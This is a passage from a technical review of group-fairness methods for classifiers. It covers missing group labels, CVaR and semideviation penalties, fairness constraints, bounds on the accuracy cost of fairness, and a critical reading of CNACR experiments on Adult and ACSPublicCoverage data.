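A developer who knows the labelling error rates can therefore divide $\kappa$ by this factor. In the example with equal groups, a weight of 1.67 on the recorded groups is equivalent to a weight of 1 on the true ones, so it keeps the protection against levelling down. But the correction magnifies sampling noise, and it depends on the label errors being unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier misjudges 20 of 100 people in each of two groups, and the records place all 20 misjudged people from group 1 in group 2. Group 1 then appears to have an error rate of zero and group 2 a rate of 33%, although the true rates are equal.

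### Partly missing labels

Group labels are often missing. US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race, religion or sex, with exceptions such as testing their own compliance. People may also withhold the information because they fear discrimination, so labels can be missing more often for some groups than for others.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, estimate the probability that each person with a missing group label belongs to each group. Their model learns these probabilities together with the classifier and estimates how often members of each group withhold their label. During training, the method fills in the missing labels at random according to the probabilities, calculates the fairness penalty, and averages the result over 100 draws. It blocks the penalty's gradient from reaching the group probabilities,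 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by changing the estimates of who belongs to which group.

Filling in group labels at random preserves uncertainty that assigning everyone to the most likely group would discard. Whether it gives the right gap in risk between groups depends on the source of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the features divide the population into two equal halves, and group 1 makes up 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. The risk could be 0.10 for everyone in the first half and 0.40 for everyone in the second, or it could be 0.10 for everyone in group 1 and 0.40 for everyone in group 2.

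| Mistakes depend on | True gap | Gap using the most likely group | Gap using random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features only | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The group only | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Random draws are accurate in the first case but miss almost two thirds of the gap in the second. The second case is common when a feature predicts the outcome differently in different groups, which is one of the problems a fairness penalty should detect. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) deals with the same difficulty in audits that estimate race from probabilities. It bounds the error in terms of how strongly outcomes and group remain related once the probabilities are known.

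Real labels for part of the sample reduce the problem. Jiang and colleagues hid between 10% and 80% of the group labels, at different rates for different groups, and generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods did. Their estimates of the share of labels hidden were less reliable. For one set of face images, the true rates were 20% and 40%, but the estimates were 8% and 44%.

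### No group labels

With no labels at all, one option is to protect every group that anyone could define. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, measure the largest gap between any group's average loss and the population's, multiplied by a weight for that group:

$$\max_g\ w(g)\,\big|\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid g]-\mathbb E[\ell]\,\big|.$$

If every group has the same weight, no finite sample can give a reliable estimate of the measure, because a group too rare to appear in the sample could have a very high loss. A reliable estimate is possible if each group's weight is a positive power of its share of the population. Sorting people by loss is then enough to find the worst group, because that group always consists of everyone above or everyone below some loss threshold.

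When the weight is the square root of the group's share $p_g$, the measure is never larger than the standard deviation of individual losses, because the variance of those losses is at least $p_g$ times the square of group $g$'s gap. Penalising this variance therefore limits the gap for every group. Khani and colleagues halved the variance on four datasets while raising the average loss by 2–3%. They also tested a "coarse" version for known groups, which penalises the variance of group risks. Later work applied this penalty to federated learning.

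The guarantee is weak for small groups. In the running example, the average risk is 0.16 and the standard deviation of the zero-one losses is 0.37. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of C's share limits C's gap to 1.16, which is uninformative because a gap between error rates cannot exceed 1. The actual gap is 0.24. The variance of zero-one losses is also just the error rate times one minus the error rate, so it does not depend on how mistakes are divided among groups. The penalty can add information beyond the average error rate only if the loss also reflects the classifier's confidence.

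Later work applies CVaR, or the superquantile, to individual losses. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, minimise

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell)+\epsilon\,\mathbb E[\ell],$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the tail and $\epsilon$ is now the weight on the average. No group with at least a share $\rho$ of the population can have an average loss above the CVaR, since no such group can be worse off than the worst-served fraction $\rho$. The case $\epsilon=0$ corresponds to the method Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018. Any positive $\epsilon$ protects low-risk people from needless harm, as in the mix for known groups. In the federated version, all clients share one loss threshold, so the tail can contain many people from one hospital and few from another.

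However, the people with the highest losses may have nothing in common except outcomes that are hard to predict. Suppose everyone has the same features and 80% of them repay their loans. Ordinary training with the log loss predicts a repayment probability of 0.8. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the worst-served 40% consists of the 20% who default and an equal number who repay, so a prediction of 0.5 minimises the CVaR. The same is true for any smaller $\rho$. Papadaki and colleagues note that their objective shares this property with an earlier method, blind Pareto fairness. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, there is a critical group size at which the best classifier assigns equal probability to every class. A developer who lowers $\rho$ to protect smaller groups can therefore end up with a classifier that ignores people's features and so treats everyone the same.

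## Hard fairness constraints and the price of fairness in theory

With the penalty, the developer chooses how much weight to give the gaps between groups, and the size of the remaining gap depends on the data. With constraint methods, the developer instead sets a limit on the gap, and training searches for the most accurate classifier within that limit. Like the number of errors, a true positive rate changes in jumps as the classifier's parameters vary, so each method replaces the limit with something easier to handle.

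### A limit on covariance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, work with the signed distance $d_\theta(x)$ from a person's features to the decision boundary, which is positive on the approval side and negative on the other. With $z_i=1$ for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, they require

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\Big|\le c.$$

The left side is the absolute covariance between group membership and distance. For a linear classifier with $d_\theta(x)=\theta^\top x$, the constraint is equivalent to two linear constraints, so training stays convex. The left side also equals $p(1-p)$ times the absolute gap between the groups' average distances, where $p$ is one group's share. This is the order-1 semideviation for two groups, with average distances in place of group risks.

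The covariance can be zero even when approval rates differ. In the earlier example with ten people per group, it is zero although the classifier approves 100% of one group and 80% of the other. The covariance can also be nonzero when approval rates are equal. If everyone in one group is at distance 1 and everyone in the other at distance 2, the classifier approves them all, but the covariance is $p(1-p)$. This contradicts the claim in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020) that equal approval rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large sample.

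To equalise error rates, Zafar and colleagues count only the distances of misclassified people. The constraint then contains a difference of concave functions and is no longer convex, so they solve a series of convex approximations, which may reach only a local optimum. Each constraint covers one sensitive feature, and a feature with several categories needs a separate 0/1 variable for each category. They also offer the reverse problem, which minimises the covariance subject to a limit on the training loss, and recommend it where discrimination law accepts business necessity as a defence.

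### Equal average scores

Donini and colleagues compare only people with the positive label and measure the gap with a linear loss. For a linear classifier with score $\langle w,x\rangle$, their constraint becomes

$$|\langle w,\,u_a-u_b\rangle|\le\epsilon,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the average feature vectors of the two groups' positive examples. This constraint is linear in $w$, and the kernel version has the same form.

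At $\epsilon=0$, a change of features can replace the fairness constraint on a linear classifier. Suppose good applicants average 5 units of income and 3 of savings in one group, and 3 and 2 in the other, so the difference between the groups is (2, 1). The new feature "savings minus half of income" averages 0.5 in both groups, so any linear classifier that uses only this feature gives good applicants the same average score in each. The classifier then has one feature instead of two, since it can no longer use income and savings separately.

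The main method handles two groups, and the paper's supplement briefly discusses more than two. With $k$ groups, exact equality would remove up to $k-1$ features in this way.

### Reductions to weighted training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, hold each group's rate within a tolerance $c$ of the overall rate. For equal opportunity, the constraint is

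$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=s)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1)\big|\le c\quad\text{for every group } s.$$

Two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can therefore differ by up to $2c$, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out. The method handles any number of groups, using two inequalities per group for equal opportunity and four for equalised odds.

To make the problem convex, Agarwal and colleagues allow randomised classifiers, which pick one of several ordinary classifiers at random for each decision. Error rates and gaps are then linear in the mixing proportions. For example, if one classifier has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 0.5, and another has an error rate of 16% and a gap of 0.1 in the same direction, an even mixture has an error rate of 13% and a gap of 0.3.

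The algorithm gives each inequality a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative number that sets how heavily violations of it are penalised. In each round, it trains a classifier on examples weighted according to the current multipliers, then raises the multipliers of the violated constraints and lowers the others. The final classifier is an equal mixture of the classifiers from all rounds. Its training error is close to the lowest possible under the constraints, provided that each round of weighted training finds the true minimum. In practice, developers usually minimise a surrogate loss in each round, so this guarantee is only approximate.

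In the earlier lending example, group 1 has the lower true positive rate. If $\lambda$ is the multiplier on group 1's shortfall, a good applicant from group 1 has a weight of $1+5\lambda$ in the next round and one from group 2 has a weight of $1-5\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as CNACR's middle multipliers at $\kappa_{\text{mid}}=1$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.2, group 2's weight is negative, and the algorithm levels down by relabelling good applicants from group 2 as people who would default, so the trained classifier refuses more of them.

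*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient method from binary to multiclass classification. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) deal with limits on ratios, which are not convex in general. To require an EO-ratio of at least 0.8, for example, a developer can solve a series of problems with linear constraints and keep the most accurate solution. One problem requires all true positive rates to lie between 0.72 and 0.90, another between 0.76 and 0.95, and so on.

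### Limits that survive small shifts in the data

The three methods above enforce their limits on the training data. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto, 2021) instead limits the largest gap in true positive rates across all distributions within a set distance of the data. It uses the type-∞ Wasserstein distance, under which each person's features may move by at most a chosen radius.

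Suppose a classifier approves nine of ten good applicants in each of two groups. Two of the approved applicants in group 1 and the refused one in group 2 are within the radius of the boundary. The measured gap is zero, but small shifts could leave seven approvals in group 1 and ten in group 2. The worst-case gap is therefore 30 points, so a limit of 10 points would exclude this classifier.

Wang and colleagues replace the worst-case gap with a conservative estimate, which gives an optimisation problem with binary variables. Standard software can solve this problem but is slow on large data sets, so Wang and colleagues also give a convex version based on the hinge loss. Another version allows for errors in the labels and group records. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020) applies the same idea to logistic regression and keeps the problem convex by measuring unfairness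 with log-probabilities. The semideviation penalty, by contrast, guards against changes in the groups' proportions.

| Method | What it limits | What makes it tractable | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Covariance between group membership and distance to the boundary | Linear for demographic parity, repeated convex approximation for error rates | Two per constraint, more with extra constraints |
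| Equal average scores | Gap in average score among positives | Linear loss in place of the error count | Two, with an extension |
| Reductions | Difference between each group's rate and the overall rate | Random mixtures of classifiers | Any number |
| Wasserstein-robust | Worst-case gap in true positive rates | Conservative estimate, with a convex hinge version | Two |

### How much the penalty can cost

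None of these limits says in advance how much accuracy it will cost. The penalty does come with a bound on its cost. Let $f_0$ minimise the average risk on the training data, let $f_\kappa$ minimise the penalised objective on the same data with the same weights, and write $D$ for the upper semideviation. Since no classifier has a lower objective than $f_\kappa$,

$$\bar L(f_\kappa)+\kappa D(f_\kappa)\le\bar L(f_0)+\kappa D(f_0).$$

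Rearranging gives

$$\bar L(f_\kappa)-\bar L(f_0)\le\kappa\,\big(D(f_0)-D(f_\kappa)\big)\le\kappa\,D(f_0).$$

The rise in average training loss is at most $\kappa$ times the fall in the semideviation, and so at most $\kappa D(f_0)$. A developer can calculate this limit from the ordinary classifier before training with the penalty. If the running example is the result of ordinary training, $D(f_0)$ is 0.036 at order 1, so a penalty with $\kappa=1$ can raise the average risk from 0.160 to at most 0.196. At order 2, the largest possible rise is 0.079. The order-1 semideviation is never larger than the average risk, so an order-1 penalty with $\kappa=1$ can at most double the average training loss on any data set.

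In the example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the order-1 penalty with $\kappa=1$ lowers the semideviation from 0.288 to 0.223, so the average risk can rise by at most 0.065, and it actually rises by 0.032. If the objective also penalises large coefficients, as CNACR's does, the bound applies to the average loss plus the coefficient penalty.

The bound applies to the surrogate loss on the training data, not to accuracy on new data. If one person's hinge loss rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the average barely changes, but the prediction for that person goes from right to wrong. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so if the risks in the running example are hinge risks, the penalised classifier misclassifies at most 19.6% of the training examples. The ordinary classifier might have misclassified far fewer. Accuracy on new people can fall by more than the bound, or rise.

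### The penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier

Every penalised classifier solves a constrained problem. If $f_\kappa$ has a semideviation of $\tau$, no classifier with a semideviation of at most $\tau$ can have a lower average risk, because it would then have a lower objective than $f_\kappa$. The converse holds for every limit $\tau$ above zero if the developer allows random mixtures of classifiers: some $\kappa$ gives the same solution as the limit. This $\kappa$ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which average risk rises as the developer tightens the limit.

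In Hashimoto and colleagues' example, the average risk is $\theta^2-1.6\,\theta+1$ and the order-1 semideviation is $0.36\,\theta$ for $\theta\ge0$. The matching weight is therefore $\kappa=(1.6-2\theta)/0.36$.

| Limit on the semideviation | θ | Gap between group risks | Average risk | Matching κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.288 (no effect) | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.223 | 0.62 | 2.48 | 0.39 | 1 |
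| 0.144 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.52 | 2.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.44 |

Halving the gap requires a $\kappa$ of 2.22, but the coherent penalty allows at most 1. A larger $\kappa$ would do no needless harm in this example, because the majority's weight in training stays positive even when $\kappa$ is 4.44. However, the objective no longer guarantees this once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.

The penalty limits the loss of accuracy but does not guarantee a limit on the gap between groups. A developer who must keep the gap below some figure, for legal reasons for example, therefore needs a constraint and has to accept whatever loss of accuracy it causes. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same decision satisfies equal opportunity at any tolerance, but a classifier that does this is useless.

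The constraint's guarantee is also limited, since it applies to a proxy, to the training data, or to both. Donini and colleagues prove a bound on how far the gap on new data can exceed the tolerance. The bound shrinks as the number of positive examples in each group grows, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups. As a practical compromise, the developer can train with several values of $\kappa$ up to 1 and choose the smallest that meets the target on separate data. If none does, the developer can try order 2 or use a constraint.

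### The smallest possible loss of accuracy

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable whatever the method. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate classifier possible when the gap in true positive rates between two groups may be at most $\alpha$. If the classifier can use a person's group, it sets a separate threshold for each:

$$\text{better-off group: }\frac{1}{2-\lambda/p_1},\qquad\text{worse-off group: }\frac{1}{2+\lambda/p_2}.$$

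Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the whole population who are positives in group 1 and group 2, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the gap. For the lender, both shares are 0.1. With $\lambda=0.05$, the lender would approve applicants from the better-off group when their repayment probability exceeds 0.67, and those from the other group when it exceeds 0.40. An order-1 penalty within the positive class with $\kappa=1$ gives the same thresholds.

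The multiplier $\lambda$ is again the rise in the error rate per unit of gap removed. Hou and Zhang show that it is at most $p_1$ when the classifier can use the group, because levelling down is always possible. Refusing another 1% of the good applicants in the better-off group, chosen at random, narrows the gap by one point and adds at most $p_1$ points to the error rate. The best classifier cannot add more error than that for the same reduction in the gap.

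If the classifier cannot use the group, it has to rely on features that predict group membership. When those features predict it poorly, narrowing the gap slightly can require changing many decisions, and for some populations the price of fairness is of order $1/\alpha$. Hou and Zhang simulated this case with five features, using 1,000 people to train the classifier and 1,000 to adjust it. Their method aims to keep the gap on new data below the limit with 95% probability.

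| Largest gap allowed | Lowest possible error | Error of Hou and Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| 0.17 | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| 0.14 | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.11 | 24.9% | 29.4% |
| 0.08 | 26.3% | 31.2% |

Tightening the limit on the gap from 0.20 to 0.17 lowers accuracy by at least 0.6 points, and tightening it from 0.11 to 0.08 lowers it by at least 1.4. These losses are about 0.2 and 0.47 per unit of gap. In this population, positives in the two groups are 49% and 12% of all people, so an order-1 penalty within the positive class with $\kappa=1$ offsets a loss of only $0.49\times0.12/0.61$, or about 0.096, per unit of gap. Even applied to the best possible classifier, it would leave a gap above 0.17. Reaching a gap of 0.08 would require a $\kappa$ of nearly 5. At order 2, $\kappa=1$ offsets a loss of about 0.22 per unit of gap, because the worse-off group is the smaller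 one.

The last column shows how much accuracy is lost in order to be confident about new data. Hou and Zhang tighten the limit by about 0.07 to allow for sampling error, so a limit of 0.08 becomes roughly 0.01 on the sample. The gap then stayed below 0.091 in 95% of runs. A rival method without this margin had a lower error, 27.2%, but its gap exceeded 0.20 in 5% of runs. The simulation uses a much smaller margin than Hou and Zhang's theorem, which requires more than 20 for samples of this size, although a gap can never exceed 1. The support for their guarantee here is therefore only empirical.

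Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) extend the theory to more groups in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. They prove that limiting the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate is equivalent to adding a penalty with a separate multiplier, positive or negative, for each group. The semideviation penalty has a single $\kappa$ for all groups, so it cannot in general reproduce such a set of limits.

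*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) also covers several classes. Its best classifier adds an adjustment to the expected loss of each possible decision, averaged over groups and weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each. A linear program determines the adjustments. The paper also gives a second reason why accuracy tends to drop quickly at tight limits, which is that errors in the estimated probabilities do more harm as the limit tightens.

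All these minimum losses in accuracy are relative to the most accurate classifier possible. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way is usually less accurate than that, so a penalty or constraint may both narrow the gap between groups and improve accuracy on new data.

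## Experiments on fairness and accuracy

Williamson and Menon tested CVaR in 2019, and Dentcheva and Tian tested CNACR in 2025 and 2026. All their fairness experiments use linear classifiers.

Dentcheva and Tian measure performance by the F1 score instead of accuracy. For a given class,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{people correctly assigned to the class}}{\text{people assigned to the class}+\text{people truly in the class}}.$$

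F1 equals 1 if the classifier finds everyone in the class and nobody else. With two classes, researchers often calculate it for each and take the average.

### CVaR on income data

Williamson and Menon used a synthetic dataset with two features, taken from Donini and colleagues, and the Adult dataset, which contains census details for 48,842 Americans and records whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups in Adult were men and women. They trained linear classifiers with a squared hinge loss, gave the two classes equal weight, and raised the CVaR level α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For each level, they averaged the results over 100 random splits, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They measured the balanced error, which is the mean of the two classes' error rates, and the absolute gap in true positive rates between the groups.

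On both datasets, raising α narrowed the gap and increased the balanced error. The paper also compares CVaR with an SVM and with the method of Donini and colleagues on a single split, and finds CVaR "competitive" with Donini's method. It gives these results only as graphs and calls the experiments an illustration.

The highest levels of α are less informative than they seem because they give the same objective. Women make up about a third of the Adult dataset, so CVaR equals the worst-group risk at both α = 0.8 and α = 0.9.

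Another test used a census weight as the sensitive feature. Few people share the same weight, so almost every person was a separate group. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 made people's margins more alike. None of these experiments tested the upper semideviation.

### CNACR on drug-use data

Dentcheva and Tian (2025) compared CNACR with a plain SVM and with the Wasserstein-robust classifier of Wang and colleagues. The data came from 1,885 people who reported their drug use and completed a personality questionnaire, and the task was to predict whether a person had used a drug in the last year. In each of 20 runs, Dentcheva and Tian set aside 30% of the data for testing and flipped the recorded gender of 20% of the remaining people. They then split the remaining data 4 to 1 into training and validation sets. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest F1 among those with an EO-ratio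 of at least 0.90 on the validation set. If no settings reached 0.90, they chose those with the highest EO-ratio.

| Method | F1 (mean ± standard deviation) | EO-ratio (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| CNACR | 0.810 ± 0.016 | 0.896 ± 0.061 |
| Wasserstein-robust | 0.793 ± 0.021 | 0.869 ± 0.060 |
| SVM | 0.815 ± 0.013 | 0.788 ± 0.050 |

CNACR raised the EO-ratio by nearly 11 points over the SVM and lowered F1 by half a point. If the runs were independent, the EO-ratio gain would be about six standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. CNACR's lead over the Wasserstein method is less certain, at about 1.4 standard errors for the EO-ratio and 2.8 for F1. Dentcheva and Tian acknowledge that the two methods' fairness results overlap heavily, and claim only that CNACR is at least as fair and predicts better.

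The validation set also contained flipped gender labels, which made the target of 0.90 easier to meet. For example, if the groups have equally many positives and true positive rates of 95% and 80%, the ratio of the rates is 0.84. With 20% of the labels flipped, the measured rates are 92% and 83%, so the classifier appears to reach 0.90. This may be why both fairness methods fell short of the target on the test data.

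An earlier version of the paper used the same data but measured demographic parity. It compared CNACR with a method by Rychener, Taskesen and Kuhn that penalises differences between the groups' distributions of predictions. On clean data, that method was fairer than CNACR, and all three methods had similar F1 scores. The comparison does not favour CNACR, which compares groups only among people with the same true label and so does not aim at demographic parity.

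### Robustness without groups

Dentcheva and Tian (2025) also tested the inner penalty alone, using 1,000 images of each of three handwritten digits and moving 10% of each class into the other classes. Over 100 runs, the penalised classifier had a higher F1 than the ordinary Crammer–Singer classifier at every $\kappa$ shown, from 0.05 to 0.95, and smaller values of $\kappa$ worked better. At $\kappa=0.05$, the average test losses for the three digits fell from 2.28 to 1.92, from 1.10 to 0.94 and from 3.56 to 2.92.

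This effect is surprisingly large, because a penalty with $\kappa=0.05$ changes each image's weight by less than 5%. Regularisation may explain it. As printed, the ordinary classifier's objective adds up the average losses of the classes, while the penalised objective takes their mean. With the same $\sigma$, the penalised classifier would therefore have three times as much regularisation relative to its loss with three classes, and ten times as much with ten. In a test with ten digits, 150 images of each and 90% of the pixels removed, the test losses fell by about 40%. Stronger regularisation might explain why the advantage grew with the number of classes. However, at $\kappa=0.01$ the penalised classifier did not differ significantly from the ordinary one, which counts against this explanation.

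### Adult with wrong group labels

In their 2026 paper, Dentcheva and Tian used the Adult dataset again, with larger experiments and more comparison methods. In each of 100 runs they drew 20,000 people, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest. They ran every method once with correct group labels and once with 20% of the training labels flipped. They compared CNACR with a plain SVM, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, the equal-average-score constraint of Donini and colleagues, and the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. CNACR's weights were 0.1 for the inner penalty, 1 for the middle and 0.5 for the outer throughout.

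The experiments also use two other measures of fairness. The Gini coefficient measures the spread of the groups' true positive rates relative to their average, so 0 means the rates are equal. The rejection rate is the share of runs in which a chi-square test at the 5% level finds unequal true positive rates. A perfectly fair classifier would still fail about 5% of these tests by chance.

The results for men and women are as follows.

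| Method | EO-ratio, correct / flipped | Gini, correct / flipped | Rejections, correct / flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.833 / 0.833 | 0.0219 / 0.0219 | 76% / 76% |
| CNACR | 0.953 / 0.946 | 0.0062 / 0.0071 | 8% / 13% |
| Covariance | 0.948 / 0.947 | 0.0069 / 0.0071 | 6% / 8% |
| Equal average scores | 0.927 / 0.905 | 0.0095 / 0.0124 | 20% / 33% |
| Reductions | 0.939 / 0.903 | 0.0080 / 0.0127 | 12% / 33% |

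CNACR and the covariance constraint were statistically indistinguishable on EO-ratio and Gini coefficient. The flipped labels barely affected the covariance constraint, probably because random flips shrink a covariance but leave a covariance of zero at zero. A classifier that meets a strict covariance limit with the flipped labels will therefore roughly meet it with the correct ones. CNACR had the higher F1, 0.787 with flipped labels, compared with 0.775 for the covariance constraint and 0.781 for the SVM.

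With three racial groups (85% White, 10% Black and 5% other), CNACR did better against its rivals. It raised the EO-ratio from the SVM's 0.743 to 0.876 with correct labels and 0.874 with flipped ones. It beat the covariance constraint by 0.0175 (p = 0.004).

| Method | Gini, flipped labels | F1, flipped labels | Rejections, correct / flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.0139 | 0.781 | 54% / 54% |
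| CNACR | 0.0067 | 0.789 | 10% / 18% |
| Covariance | 0.0084 | 0.780 | 12% / 14% |
| Reductions | 0.0113 | 0.780 | 16% / 35% |

CNACR did less well on the chi-square tests. The covariance constraint had fewer rejections in three of the four settings, and CNACR had fewer only for race with correct labels.

The p-values in these comparisons are also too small. Each run draws 20,000 people from the same 48,842, so the runs overlap, but the t-tests treat them as independent. The tuning, however, favours the rivals, because Dentcheva and Tian tried several settings for each rival and reported the best, but kept CNACR's weights fixed. They do not explain how they chose the best setting. If they chose the one with the highest EO-ratio, that may have lowered the rivals' F1.

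### From California to eight states

The task in ACSPublicCoverage, a dataset from the American Community Survey, is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained every classifier on 20,000 people from California and tested it on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. They repeated this 100 times for each of three sets of groups: two sexes, five racial groups, and the ten combinations of sex and race. In California, the share of people with public coverage differs little between groups, from 36.0% to 39.4% across the ten combinations.

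The table gives averages over the eight states.

| Groups | Measure | SVM | CNACR | Covariance | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | EO-ratio | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| | Gini | 0.0128 | 0.0084 | 0.0130 | 0.0128 |
| | Rejections | 6.5% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Race | EO-ratio | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| | Gini | 0.0258 | 0.0174 | 0.0250 | 0.0276 |
| | Rejections | 11.0% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
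| Sex and race | EO-ratio | 0.565 | 0.665 | 0.563 | 0.530 |
| | Gini | 0.0420 | 0.0298 | 0.0424 | 0.0481 |
| | Rejections | 8.0% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 15.6% |

CNACR had the best EO-ratio and Gini coefficient in every state for all three sets of groups. The covariance constraint hardly changed the SVM, and the equal-average-score constraint gave similar results. The paper reports results for the equal-average-score constraint for the ten combinations as well as for sex, although it describes that method as limited to two groups.

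The reductions method fitted its constraint to data from California. It cut the rejections for race in that state from the SVM's 21 in 100 runs to 6, but raised them from 6 to 35 in Massachusetts and from 7 to 22 in Georgia. A constraint that holds in one population can therefore make a classifier less fair in another.

CNACR's lead over the SVM in EO-ratio rose from 0.017 for sex to 0.072 for race and 0.101 for both together. Dentcheva and Tian conclude that CNACR's advantage grows with the number of groups. But as a share of the SVM's distance from a perfect ratio of 1, the lead fell from 34% for sex to 28% for race and 23% for both.

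Much of the SVM's apparent unfairness may also be sampling noise. Its EO-ratio falls from 0.951 with two groups to 0.565 with ten, but the chi-square test rejects equality in only 8% of runs with ten groups, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Smaller groups increase this noise, as Lum and colleagues showed for other measures.

CNACR's average F1 was almost the same as the SVM's, but this average hides opposite changes in different states.

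| State | SVM | CNACR, sex | CNACR, race | CNACR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.627 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| New York | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.668 |
| Massachusetts | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| Arizona | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Illinois | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Florida | 0.678 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.656 |
| Georgia | 0.691 | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.662 |
| Texas | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.640 |

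In Texas, Georgia and Florida, F1 fell by 2.4 to 3.6 points when the groups were men and women. Dentcheva and Tian explain that public coverage is much lower in these three states than in the other five.

F1 never differs by more than about 0.003 across the last three columns, where the penalty compared two, five and ten groups respectively. This suggests that the choice of groups had little influence on the classifier.

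### Which penalty weight does the work

Dentcheva and Tian tested this by varying each penalty weight from 0 to 1 while holding the other two at their usual values, with 20 runs per setting. They discuss the results for the middle weight, which penalises gaps between groups within a class, and the outer weight, which penalises gaps between classes. They give no results for the inner weight. The table shows how the Gini coefficient changed.

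| Data and groups | Middle weight from 0 to 1 | Outer weight from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.0194 → 0.0066 | 0.0087 → 0.0060 |
| Adult, race | 0.0132 → 0.0083 | 0.0113 → 0.0054 |
| ACSPublicCoverage, sex | almost no change | 0.0145 → 0.0076 |
| ACSPublicCoverage, race | almost no change | 0.0311 → 0.0140 |

On Adult, the middle weight works as intended. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the EO-ratio from 0.851 to 0.950 for sex and from 0.764 to 0.839 for race, with no detectable loss of F1. This is the best evidence in the three papers that penalising group gaps can improve fairness with little loss of accuracy, because nothing else about the classifier changed. The figures are still rough, since with the same weights CNACR's EO-ratio for race averaged 0.876 over the main 100 runs but 0.839 over these 20.

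On ACSPublicCoverage, the middle weight had almost no effect, and the gains came from the outer weight. With the outer weight at 0, the Gini coefficients were 0.0145 and 0.0311, close to the plain SVM's 0.0148 and 0.0351 in California. But the outer weight compares people who have public coverage with people who do not, rather than comparing groups.

### Class balancing as an explanation

The outer penalty gives more weight to the class with the higher risk, which is often the smaller class. In California, about 37% of people have public coverage. If this class has the higher risk, an outer weight of 0.5 multiplies its influence by about 1.31 and the other class's by about 0.81, a ratio of 1.6. Giving both classes equal total weight, a standard technique for unbalanced data, requires a ratio of 0.63/0.37, or 1.7. CNACR's outer penalty is therefore close to ordinary class balancing on this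 dataset.

Class balancing makes a classifier predict the smaller class more often. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people, of whom 370 have coverage.

| | Ordinary | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, predicted covered | 150 | 240 |
| Not covered, predicted covered | 80 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| F1, covered class | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| F1, average of both classes | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| True positive rate | 41% | 65% |

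The balanced classifier makes 20 more mistakes but has a higher F1. Its EO-ratio can also be higher even if the gap between the groups' true positive rates stays the same, because the gap is smaller relative to higher rates. For example, with a gap of four points, rates of 38.5% and 42.5% give an EO-ratio of 0.91, while rates of 63% and 67% give 0.94. The Gini coefficient falls for the same reason, by more than a third in this example. On ACSPublicCoverage it fell by a similar amount however the groups were defined, with drops of 34% for sex, 33% for race and 29% for both.

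The same example explains the losses in the three states with low coverage. Suppose both classifiers keep their true and false positive rates, but only 20% of people have coverage instead of 37%. There are now more uncovered people to misclassify, and the average F1 is 0.62 for the balanced classifier and 0.64 for the ordinary one, assuming that F1 is averaged over both classes, as it appears to be in the 2025 paper. If a developer balances classes for California, the classifier will predict coverage too often in Texas.

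Class balancing thus fits the published pattern, but this explanation remains an inference because the tables in the 2026 paper include neither accuracy nor the true positive rates themselves. A simple test would be to compare CNACR with an SVM that has class weights of 1.7 to 1. If that SVM matched CNACR on ACSPublicCoverage, the gains there should not be attributed to the penalty on group gaps.

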